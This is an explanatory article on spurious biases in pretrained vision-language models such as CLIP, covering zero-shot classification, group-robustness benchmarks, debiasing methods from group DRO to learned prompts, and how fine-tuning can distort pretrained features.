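# Fine-tuning versus out-of-the-box use of pretrained models for robustness to spurious biases

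## How a pretrained model classifies without training, and how a bias misleads it

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on very broad data and many people then use for different tasks. A well-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them. CLIP can sort images into classes that a user names in words, without having seen any examples of the task. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

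The same training data also teach the model misleading associations. Photographs of seabirds mostly show water, so water in the background can push the model towards the answer "waterbird" whatever the bird is. Language models learn similar associations from text. Fine-tuning, which means further training some or all of the model's weights on data for a task, can weaken such an association. But it requires labelled data and access to the weights, and it can make the model worse at tasks it could already do. The alternative is to use the model as it is, perhaps with a correction that needs no training.

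### Classifying images with words

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns an image into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it, and a text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Both vectors have the same number of entries, so a user can compare an image with a sentence directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length one. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

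Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how the two encoders came to match. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 images with their texts. It adjusted both encoders so that the similarity between each image and its own text went up, and the similarity between that image and every other text in the batch went down. This is contrastive training. Classification reuses the result:

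1. Write one prompt per class, for example "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird".
2. Run each prompt through the text encoder and store the embeddings, which then serve for every image.
3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each prompt embedding.
5. Pick the class with the highest similarity.

In symbols, with $\phi_I$ for the image encoder, $\phi_T$ for the text encoder and $t_c$ for the prompt of class $c$, the prediction for an image $x$ is

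$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \cos\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big).$$

CLIP also rescales the similarities and turns them into probabilities, which does not change the winner.

The procedure amounts to a linear classifier in which each prompt embedding serves as the weights for its class. These weights come from the text encoder, whereas an ordinary classifier learns them from labelled examples. As a result, anything that often appeared with the word "waterbird" in the pretraining data, including water, can affect the weights for that class.

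### What out-of-the-box use saves

Out-of-the-box use means applying a pretrained model to a new task without labelled data or changes to its weights. This has several advantages, and a remedy for bias can lose some of them while keeping others.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images for the task. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled images. On many tasks, though, zero-shot use saves less labelling than this comparison suggests. Radford and colleagues trained a single linear layer on CLIP's unchanged embeddings and estimated how many labelled examples per class it needed to match zero-shot CLIP. The median across their datasets was 5.4, with a range from less than one to 184. For a two-class task, the median comes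 to about 11 images.

There is also no training to run, so there is no learning rate to tune and no training hardware to book. Adding a third class means writing a third prompt. One copy of the model works for every task, and Radford and colleagues tested CLIP this way on more than 30 datasets, with tasks ranging from reading text in images to recognising actions in videos. The steps above need only the embeddings, so someone using a model through a company's interface can follow them without access to the weights, provided the interface returns embeddings.

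Zero-shot CLIP can be given any set of classes, but it is not always accurate on them. It did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting lymph node tumours, recognising traffic signs and counting objects. Even leaving bias aside, its accuracy on most datasets was 10 to 25 points lower than that of a linear classifier trained on the same features with the full labelled data.

### Where the bias comes from and how to measure it

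A spurious bias is a model's reliance on a feature that correlates with a class in its training data but does not define that class. For example, a model might rely on a sea background to recognize gulls, even though gulls also fly over car parks.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* how contrastive training produces this reliance. They split CLIP's embedding of an image into a part for the object, a part for the background, a part for the particular combination of the two, and a remainder. The score for a prompt is an inner product, so it splits into the same four terms. Their analysis of the training loss shows that training strengthens frequent pairings the most. If water and waterbirds often appear together, training raises the similarity between the background part of the image and the text for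 the bird. The background can then raise the "waterbird" score of a picture of a lake with no bird in it.

They measure how strongly an object $x$ and a background $z$ go together by pointwise mutual information, $\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$. It is zero when the two occur independently and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. On a set of photographs balanced between men and women, the difference in CLIP's accuracy between the sexes correlated with this quantity for the objects around them. This is only a correlation, but their analysis predicts it.

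In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found a bias that is visible in web images. Many online pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, including pictures in LAION, a public dataset used to train some versions of CLIP. When Li and colleagues laid a similar watermark over ImageNet's validation images, zero-shot CLIP models became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons and 3.6 to 4.9 points less accurate overall. As Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, zero-shot use has no later stage that could correct a bias left by pretraining.

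To measure a bias, researchers divide the test images into groups that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, such as landbirds on water. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and the gap is the average accuracy minus that figure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used worst-group accuracy because a high average can hide low accuracy on one group. Suppose 95% of birds appear on their usual background. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on its worst group.

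Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which give the value of the spurious feature for each example. Without these labels, a user can still apply a correction but cannot use worst-group accuracy to check whether it worked.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars

Most of the evidence on these biases in image models comes from a few datasets. One is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards are labeled as waterbirds, and all other species are labeled as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, while the test set splits each class evenly between water and land.

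Because of that difference, Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. A plain average over the test images gives a different result, so averages from different papers are not always comparable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports that the dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, so correct predictions for those birds count as errors.

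*SegDebias* (2025) describes CelebA as a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender, since few of the men are blond. This correlation occurs naturally in ordinary photographs. The drawback is that gender comes with other visible differences, such as lipstick, and researchers can't swap it the way they can swap a pasted background.

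UrbanCars, from Li and colleagues, has two spurious features, the background and an object to the right of the centred car. The task is to tell urban cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). Urban cars usually appear with an alley or a crosswalk and an object such as a fireplug, while country cars usually appear with a forest or field road and an object such as a cow. The background and the object each match the class in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither matches in 0.25%.

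Li and colleagues consider worst-group accuracy too coarse here because it covers only the images where both cues mislead. They add separate measures of how far accuracy falls when the background, the object, or both are unusual. The test set is also small, with 1,000 images according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), or about 125 per group if the eight groups are equal in size. One image then changes a group's accuracy by 0.8 points, so a difference of two or three points between methods may be chance.

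The training-set counts below come from Sagawa and colleagues for Waterbirds and CelebA, and from *GRIT* (2025) for UrbanCars.

| Benchmark | Classes | Spurious feature | Groups | Training images | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | blond, not blond | gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
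| UrbanCars | urban car, country car | background and co-occurring object | 8 | 8,000 | 10 per class (both cues misleading) |

The skew in these training sets affects methods that learn from them. A zero-shot classifier never uses these sets, so any bias it shows on the test images comes from pretraining.

### A landbird over water

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, show the mechanism with a small worked example. They treat an embedding as a weighted mix of concepts, each a direction in the embedding space. Opposite concepts are negatives of each other: land is minus water, and landbird is minus waterbird. The background and the kind of bird are otherwise unrelated, at right angles. The model has to classify a picture of a landbird over water:

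- image: 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird
- class "waterbird": 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird
- class "landbird": 0.4 land + 0.6 landbird

The class embeddings contain some background because pretraining included so many pictures of waterbirds on water. The inner products are

- waterbird score: 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10
- landbird score: −0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.28 + 0.18 = −0.10

and the prediction is "waterbird", which is wrong. (The example skips the scaling to length one. Both class embeddings have the same length, so scaling would not change the winner.) The bird itself counts for the right answer by 0.18, and the water outweighs it.

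If the bird in the same picture is a waterbird, the two terms reinforce each other and sum to 0.46. The bias does no harm, and even adds confidence, as long as the bird appears in the setting where it was usually shown in the training data.

The error also requires background information in both the image embedding and the class embeddings. If the class embeddings described only the bird, the landbird class would score 0.3 and the waterbird class −0.3, however much water the picture contained. With the class embeddings as they are, the prediction changes to waterbird only when water makes up more than 60% of the image's mix. A correction can therefore work on the image embedding, the class embeddings or both.

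The weights in this example are invented, but Adila and colleagues tested a real model, CLIP ViT-B/32 (one of the smaller CLIP models), on the 5,794 Waterbirds test images with the prompts "a landbird" and "a waterbird". Average accuracy was 80.7% and worst-group accuracy was 27.9%, a gap of 52.8 points. Random guessing would score about 50% on that group.

The 27.9% probably does not describe landbirds over water, because Adila and colleagues list the worst group at 642 images, a size that fits the waterbird groups. A low score on one group also does not by itself prove that the background is at fault, since a model that leaned towards "landbird" for every picture would also do badly on waterbirds. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy on Waterbirds falls significantly from the best group to the worst across different CLIP image encoders, so the gap is not limited to this one model.

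These numbers are for a model design from 2021, and some newer models do much better on the other two benchmarks. Among the 194 public models that Sarridis and colleagues tested in 2026, the best reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Another model with practically the same ImageNet accuracy reached only 31.2% on UrbanCars. Model size does not explain such differences. Some models can now avoid the problem for some biases, but users cannot assume that a given model will.

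The usual remedy is fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues, whose method RoboShot edits the embeddings without training, object that fine-tuning undermines the key advantage of pretrained models, which is that they can be used out of the box. Adila, in the blog post *RoboShot*, is more guarded and writes only that "some might argue" that fine-tuning breaks some of the promise. The guarded version is easier to defend. Conventional fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, and it brings back the labeling and training that zero-shot classification was supposed to remove. But whether the fine-tuned model still works for other classes and tasks depends on how the fine-tuning is done.

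## Training a bias away: methods, requirements and gains

Fine-tuning alone does not remove a bias. The training sets of Waterbirds and CelebA are skewed, so ordinary training on them teaches a classifier the same shortcut. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fitted one linear layer to the frozen embeddings of CLIP ResNet-50 and reported a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 54.2% for zero-shot classification with the same model. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, a trained layer raised worst-group accuracy from 26.5% to 65.9% on Waterbirds, but only from 27.0% to 28.3% on CelebA. All of these trained layers had an average accuracy above 93%.

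The methods below make the rare groups count for more during training. They differ in how they find those groups and in how much of the model they train.

### Training the whole network

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land, so a model can get all of them wrong and still have a low average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss on the worst group instead:

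$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\hat P_g$ the training examples of group $g$, and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After every batch, it multiplies that weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. A group with a high loss therefore has a growing effect on the updates until its loss falls.

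Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. It also fails if the network can memorise the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. This happened when Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned all of a ResNet-50 on CelebA, where group DRO and ordinary training both ended at a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. On Waterbirds, the same penalty strategy gave 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training, and stopping the training early worked about as well. Small groups still generalised worse, with a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's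 loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ a constant to tune, which pushes training harder on small groups. That ResNet-50 was not a CLIP model, so these scores are historical background and can't be used to judge the CLIP results below.

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, in *Just Train Twice* (2021), avoid it by letting a biased model find the rare groups. They train a model in the ordinary way and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. Then they train a second model on the loss

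$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y;\theta)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y;\theta),$$

with $\lambda$ greater than one. A model that relies on the background mostly fails where the background misleads, so $E$ should consist largely of rare-group images. How well this works depends on how biased the first model is. On the Waterbirds training set with CLIP ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues found that $E$ contained 78.6% of the worst group, but only 24.1% of the images in $E$ belonged to it. Some of the others will have come from the other rare group, which also deserves extra weight. Just Train Twice does not escape group labels entirely, since it uses a small labelled validation set to choose its settings.

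### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reduces the effort much further. Its method, Deep Feature Reweighting, replaces only the last layer of a biased network and trains the new layer on a small set with an equal number of images from each group. This set usually comes from the validation data, and it is the only data that needs group labels.

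Retraining only the last layer can work because a biased network often still encodes the right feature. The last layer computes weighted sums of the features below it, so it cannot add information about the bird that those features lack. If new weights restore accuracy on waterbirds over land, the network already represented the bird, and the old last layer gave it too little weight. This is also the main reason to expect that a frozen model can be good enough.

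Reported gains on CLIP vary widely. Zhu and colleagues list 89.7% for Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds with CLIP ViT-L/14. For the same method, model and benchmark, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, list 51.9% when the balanced set is made by dropping images from the large groups and 65.9% when it is made by repeating images from the small ones. A balanced set cut from the training images would have at most 224 images (56 from each of four groups), which may be too few. Because the scores differ so much, a single published score for this method is weak evidence of how well it will work on another user's data.

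Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, transform the features before training the linear layer. Training a linear classifier usually includes a penalty on its squared weights, which favors features with a large spread. Suppose the background feature takes the values 5 and −5 and the bird feature the values 1 and −1. To produce a score of 1, the classifier needs a weight of 0.2 on the background, with a penalty of 0.04, or a weight of 1 on the bird, with a penalty of 1. Whitening rescales the embeddings so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated. In the rescaled coordinates $v$, the ordinary penalty is $\sum_k v_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$. Whitening changes the penalty to $\sum_k v_k^2$, which does not favor high-variance directions.

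Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over a linear layer on untouched features. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but the difference was not significant on MultiNLI, a text benchmark in which negation words correlate with contradiction. The method needs class labels but no group labels, even for choosing its settings. It assumes that the misleading feature has the large variance, which may not be true of negation words. The main image results use features from a ResNet-50 that Holstege and colleagues had already fine-tuned on the skewed data, so it is unclear how much whitening would add to frozen CLIP embeddings.

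### Small trained parts on a frozen CLIP model

An adapter is a small network that takes an embedding and returns a corrected one. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) trains a two-layer adapter on top of a frozen model with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the embeddings of images that share a class but come from different groups. The method uses images that zero-shot CLIP misclassifies as stand-ins for the rare groups. The training images therefore need only class labels, but Yang and colleagues point out that the method still uses group labels in the validation set.

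The training loss matters more than the adapter. With CLIP ViT-L/14, an adapter with ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 36.7% on CelebA and 78.4% on Waterbirds. An adapter trained with a contrastive loss reached 84.6% and 86.9%.

Project-Probe-Aggregate, the method of Zhu and colleagues, trains even less. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Project out the class directions. Stack the text embeddings of the class prompts as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and multiply every image embedding by $\Pi = I - Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$. This removes whatever lies along the class names.
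2. Train a deliberately biased classifier. Fit a linear layer that predicts the class from what is left. With the bird directions gone, the background becomes the easiest clue.
3. Infer the groups. Record for each training image whether the biased classifier got it right. Two classes with two outcomes each make four inferred groups.
4. Train with group priors. Go back to the full embeddings and fit a linear layer that predicts the inferred group. During training, add $\tau\ln\beta_g$ to the score of group $g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training images and $\tau$ is a setting close to 1. Leave this term out at test time.
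5. Combine the weights. Add up the weight vectors of the groups that belong to the same class, which leaves one vector per class.

The projection in the first step removes the class and keeps the bias, since the aim at that point is a classifier that fails in a revealing way. Zhu and colleagues support the idea with a result for linear regression. If $\gamma$ is the weight on the spurious feature before the projection, the weight afterwards is

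$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s},$$

where $r_s$ is the spurious feature and $r_o$ the contribution of the removed class features, each after subtracting what the remaining features can predict. The weight goes up whenever the two are positively correlated, as water and waterbirds are.

The true groups in the Waterbirds training set include about 3,500 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. With $\tau = 1$, the priors raise the common group's score by $\ln(3500/56)\approx 4.1$ relative to the rare group's during training. To compensate, the layer has to learn higher scores for waterbirds on land, and it keeps those higher scores at test time, when the priors are no longer applied.

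With CLIP ResNet-50, the full method reached 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA. It reached 81.6% and 70.0% without the projection, and 54.4% and 29.4% without the priors, so the priors contributed much more than the projection. Using the true groups instead of the inferred ones, which requires labelling every training image, raised the results to 86.8% and 91.5%, gains of 2.5 and 0.4 points over the full method.

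The final classifier for CLIP ResNet-50 has 4,096 trainable weights. Fitting it requires only embeddings and class labels, so someone who gets embeddings through a company's interface could train it. However, Zhu and colleagues chose the best version by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for that set.

They also present the combined classifier as optimal for the balanced group error, which is the plain average of the error rates over all groups rather than the error rate of the worst group. This claim looks too strong, because the rule that minimises this error adds rescaled group probabilities, whereas adding the weights amounts to adding the logarithms of those probabilities. The two rules can disagree when an image fits one group of a class very well and the other very badly. Adding the weights is better understood as an approximation that keeps the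 classifier simple.

### Learned prompts

Prompt tuning freezes both CLIP encoders and replaces words such as "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. It trains very few parameters, but the gradients have to pass back through the text encoder, so the user needs access to the weights. Ordinary prompt tuning picks up the bias of its training set, as any other training does. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ordinary prompt tuning reached 58.4% on Waterbirds and 23.9% on CelebA with CLIP ViT-L/14.

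Jiang and colleagues let CLIP label the spurious feature itself, with prompts that describe a bird in a forest or on water. In the group where these labels were least reliable, 72.0% were correct on Waterbirds and 97.1% on CelebA. Guessing the feature from a trained model's mistakes, in the manner of Just Train Twice, gave 16.1% and 16.5%. CLIP can evidently recognise a background quite well even when the background confuses it about the bird. Training then gives group $g$, with $N_g$ images, a weight proportional to

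$$\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta(1-\bar p_g)\big],$$

where $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct class in that group. Small groups and difficult groups both count for more. The method reached 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.4% on CelebA, again with CLIP ViT-L/14. It uses no group labels in training or validation, but the user must know the bias well enough to name it.

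Yang and colleagues trained without images. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write 1,000 short descriptions each of waterbirds, landbirds, land scenes and water scenes. Joining a bird description to a scene description at random gave 10,000 texts, with equal numbers in each group. No manual labelling was needed because the source of each half was known. CLIP places matching texts and images close together, so a prompt trained to classify the texts should also work on images.

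Training a prompt on texts at first worked only moderately, since the class name often appears in the text and matching words is easier than recognising a bird. Yang and colleagues made the task harder by training the prompt to predict the bird and the background together. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.5% to 87.8% with CLIP ViT-L/14. The same kind of prompt trained on real images, with 53 per group, scored 1.3 points lower than the one trained on texts. In the standard tests, they still used validation images with group labels to decide when to stop training.

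*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate method of this kind. They first train an image generator that splits each picture into separate concepts. They then find the concepts that a biased classifier relies on most and use them to guess labels for the spurious feature. Next, they train two branches of prompt vectors on a frozen ViT-B/16, one for the class and one for the spurious feature. Before each classification, they remove from one branch's features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses. Group DRO on the guessed groups completes the training.

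The method scored 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA. Zhao and colleagues call this the best result among methods without group labels in training, but their lead of less than one point means little because they copied most of the rival scores from papers that used different models. For Project-Probe-Aggregate, they even combine a Waterbirds score from CLIP ViT-L/14 with a CelebA score from CLIP ResNet-50. Their own ablations are more informative. Ordinary prompt tuning scored 75.0% on Waterbirds and 67.4% on CelebA, and removing the two-branch design from the full method lowered the scores by 3.9 and 2.9 points. Without an additional set of guessed labels from an older method, however, adding the two-branch design lowered the Waterbirds score from 85.6% to 83.3%. The prompts amount to only 0.11% of the backbone's parameters, but this figure excludes the image generator.

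### How large the gains are

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent with frozen CLIP encoders. Jiang and colleagues reported the scores for debiased prompt tuning, Yang and colleagues those for text-only training, and Zhu and colleagues all the others. Group DRO and Just Train Twice are used here to train only a small part of the model.

| Method | Group labels for training images | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
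|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | no | 54.2 | 55.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| Ordinary linear layer | no | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 75.1 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | yes | 73.2 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 85.6 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 61.7 | 60.2 | 83.6 | 75.6 |
| Contrastive adapter | no | 83.7 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | no | 84.3 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
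| Debiased prompt tuning | no | 81.2 | 90.0 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
| Text-only training | no training images | 84.0 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 85.3 |

The last four methods all score between 81% and 91%, although they train quite different parts. The worst group on Waterbirds has 642 test images, so a difference of two points may be chance, and the table is not enough to rank these methods. The results do support the claim that frozen CLIP embeddings contain enough information to classify the rare groups well.

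The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. For zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 on CelebA, Zhu and colleagues report 27.0%, Yang and colleagues 72.8%, and Jiang and colleagues 82.9%. These figures probably differ because the prompts did, since adding group descriptions to the prompts raised Zhu and colleagues' figure to 66.9%. Project-Probe-Aggregate gains 63 points on CelebA over its own baseline and debiased prompt tuning gains 5.5 over its own, but their final scores are only two points apart.

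### SpuriVerse: can a model learn to ignore cues it has not seen?

All of these methods deal with one task and one or two known cues. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked at large vision-language models, which take an image with a question and answer in words. They wanted cues that occur in real questions, so they started from a model's mistakes:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
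2. They asked GPT-4o whether a spurious correlation could explain each error and which feature was to blame. This left 1,717 questions, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. An image generator made ten pictures of each.
4. They kept a question if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

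The result was 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one real image and ten synthetic ones, for a total of 1,364 questions. In one example, a model misidentifies a person walking with ski poles as skiing. The last filter is loose, because with ten pictures on each side and three models to choose from, some questions may have passed by luck.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 real images. The best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1%, and two open models scored 37.9%, all below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The low scores are partly due to how the questions were chosen. They began as GPT-4o's errors, so GPT-4o's own score of 15.3% should not count against it in a comparison. But models that follow the misleading cue would be expected to score below chance. The models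 tested include o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and date from 2025 or earlier, so these results can't be assumed to hold for models of late 2026.

Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the correlation types, about 25 questions, to test fine-tuned models on correlations absent from training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, had an accuracy of 35.2% on these questions. Fine-tuning on real images of the other types raised its accuracy to 45.6%, and fine-tuning on the synthetic images of those types, of which there are ten times as many, raised it to 78.4%. Llama-3.2-11B rose from 41.6% to 59.2% with real images and 80.0% with synthetic ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions left Qwen at 34.4%, so practice with the question format does not explain its gain. Accuracy on unseen types also rose with the share of misleading examples in the training data.

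The improvement therefore carries over to correlations that the model has not trained on, but how far is less clear. The unseen types came from the same benchmarks and selection process as the training types, and in nearly all of them the most striking cue suggests a wrong answer. A model could do well by learning to avoid the obvious answer. That could also explain why Qwen's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

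*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted procedure, PURGE. It trains only the part that connects the image encoder to the language model, plus small additions to the language model's weights. One version sorts images by whether they show an object and whether they show a background cue that usually accompanies it. Training preserves correct answers on images with only the object and lowers the probability of a false "yes" on images with only the cue. In tests on LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the models invented fewer objects, and overall performance stayed stable or improved in most settings. Unlike the SpuriVerse experiment, this training teaches the model when the cue is misleading and includes examples that help it keep recognizing the object.

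## What fine-tuning costs a pretrained model, and how far the cost can be limited

After its SpuriVerse training, Qwen relied less on misleading cues but did worse on ordinary questions. Most measurements of such side effects come from fine-tuning meant to raise accuracy on some task rather than to remove a bias. They may overstate the damage from a small correction for water backgrounds, because training for a whole new task can change a model much more.

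The damage also depends on which weights the training changes. Training a linear layer or an adapter on frozen CLIP embeddings leaves both encoders unchanged, and the user can remove the added module later. Most of the losses below come from end-to-end fine-tuning, which updates the whole image encoder.

### Labels, weights, computation and separate models

Besides labelled images and access to the weights, end-to-end fine-tuning requires computation, though little compared with pretraining. For *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten image datasets, and each run needed only one graphics processor. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) notes that training a large image-text model from scratch can take hundreds of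 thousands of processor hours. But one fine-tuning run is rarely enough, since the result depends on settings such as the learning rate. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) found that small changes in these settings could greatly change accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, and that accuracy on the task's own data did not show which settings were best.

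Standard fine-tuning also replaces the prompt embeddings with a new last layer that has one output per training class, so adding a class requires more labelled images and retraining. Ilharco and colleagues avoid this by keeping the prompt embeddings as a fixed last layer and training only the image encoder, so the model still accepts any class name. They trained one CLIP ViT-L/14 on nine tasks together, then averaged its weights with the original ones (explained below). It came within 0.5 points of the accuracy of separate models for each task. This avoids storing a model for each task, but it still requires gathering the labelled data for all nine tasks in one place.

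Whether end-to-end training is worth these drawbacks depends on what the frozen features contain. On photographs of house numbers, Mukhoti and colleagues got 65.5% accuracy with a linear layer on frozen features, 69.8% with the best small trained component, and 97.3% with end-to-end fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes, the linear layer was less than three points behind end-to-end fine-tuning. The usual bias benchmarks are more like CIFAR-10, since small components trained on frozen CLIP embeddings can raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds above 80%.

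### Lower accuracy on unfamiliar images

A model trained on photographs may later have to classify sketches, or satellite images from another continent. Researchers call such a change between training and test data a distribution shift. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) tested pretrained models on ten shifts, comparing end-to-end fine-tuning with training only a new last layer on frozen features.

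On new images of the same kind as the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for training only the last layer. On shifted images, fine-tuning was less accurate, averaging 59.3% compared with 66.2%. The gap was largest when models trained on sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where fine-tuning reached 55.5% and training only the last layer reached 79.7%. Fine-tuning was more accurate on only two shifts, both with test images that closely resembled the training data.

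Kumar and colleagues trace the loss to the new last layer, which usually starts with random weights. Gradients reach the encoder through this layer, so the encoder adapts to a last layer that is still wrong, and only in the directions that the training data cover. By the end of training, the last layer fits the changed features but not the unchanged ones. They call this feature distortion.

A linear model makes the argument exact. Let the features of an input $x$ be $Bx$ and the output $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ stands for the encoder and $v$ for the last layer. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the correct outputs in $Y$. For squared error, the gradient for the encoder is

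$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. The gradient multiplied by $u$ is therefore zero, so $Bu$ never changes during training.

Suppose, for example, that the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the pretrained encoder is perfect, with $B = (1, 1)$, so the correct last-layer weight is 1. Suppose also that all the training inputs lie along the first axis, such as $(1, 0)$, whose output is 1.

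- Training only the last layer gives $v = 1$, which is correct for every input.
- Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and the first entry of $B$ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, it ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and $B \approx (1.27, 1)$.

The fine-tuned model correctly outputs 1 for $(1, 0)$ but outputs 0.79 for $(0, 1)$. The training loss is zero, so it does not reveal the error.

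Kumar and colleagues proved that, for linear models with perfect pretrained features and a random last layer, fine-tuning's error on shifted data stays above zero throughout training, so stopping early cannot remove it. In real networks, even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate that did best on the shifted test images, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone. The argument requires good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning could do better on shifted data too.

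The simplest remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, $v$ would start at 1, the gradient would be zero and the encoder would not change. On the real datasets, this two-step procedure had the best average accuracy on both ordinary test images (85.7%) and shifted ones (68.9%). It needed about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

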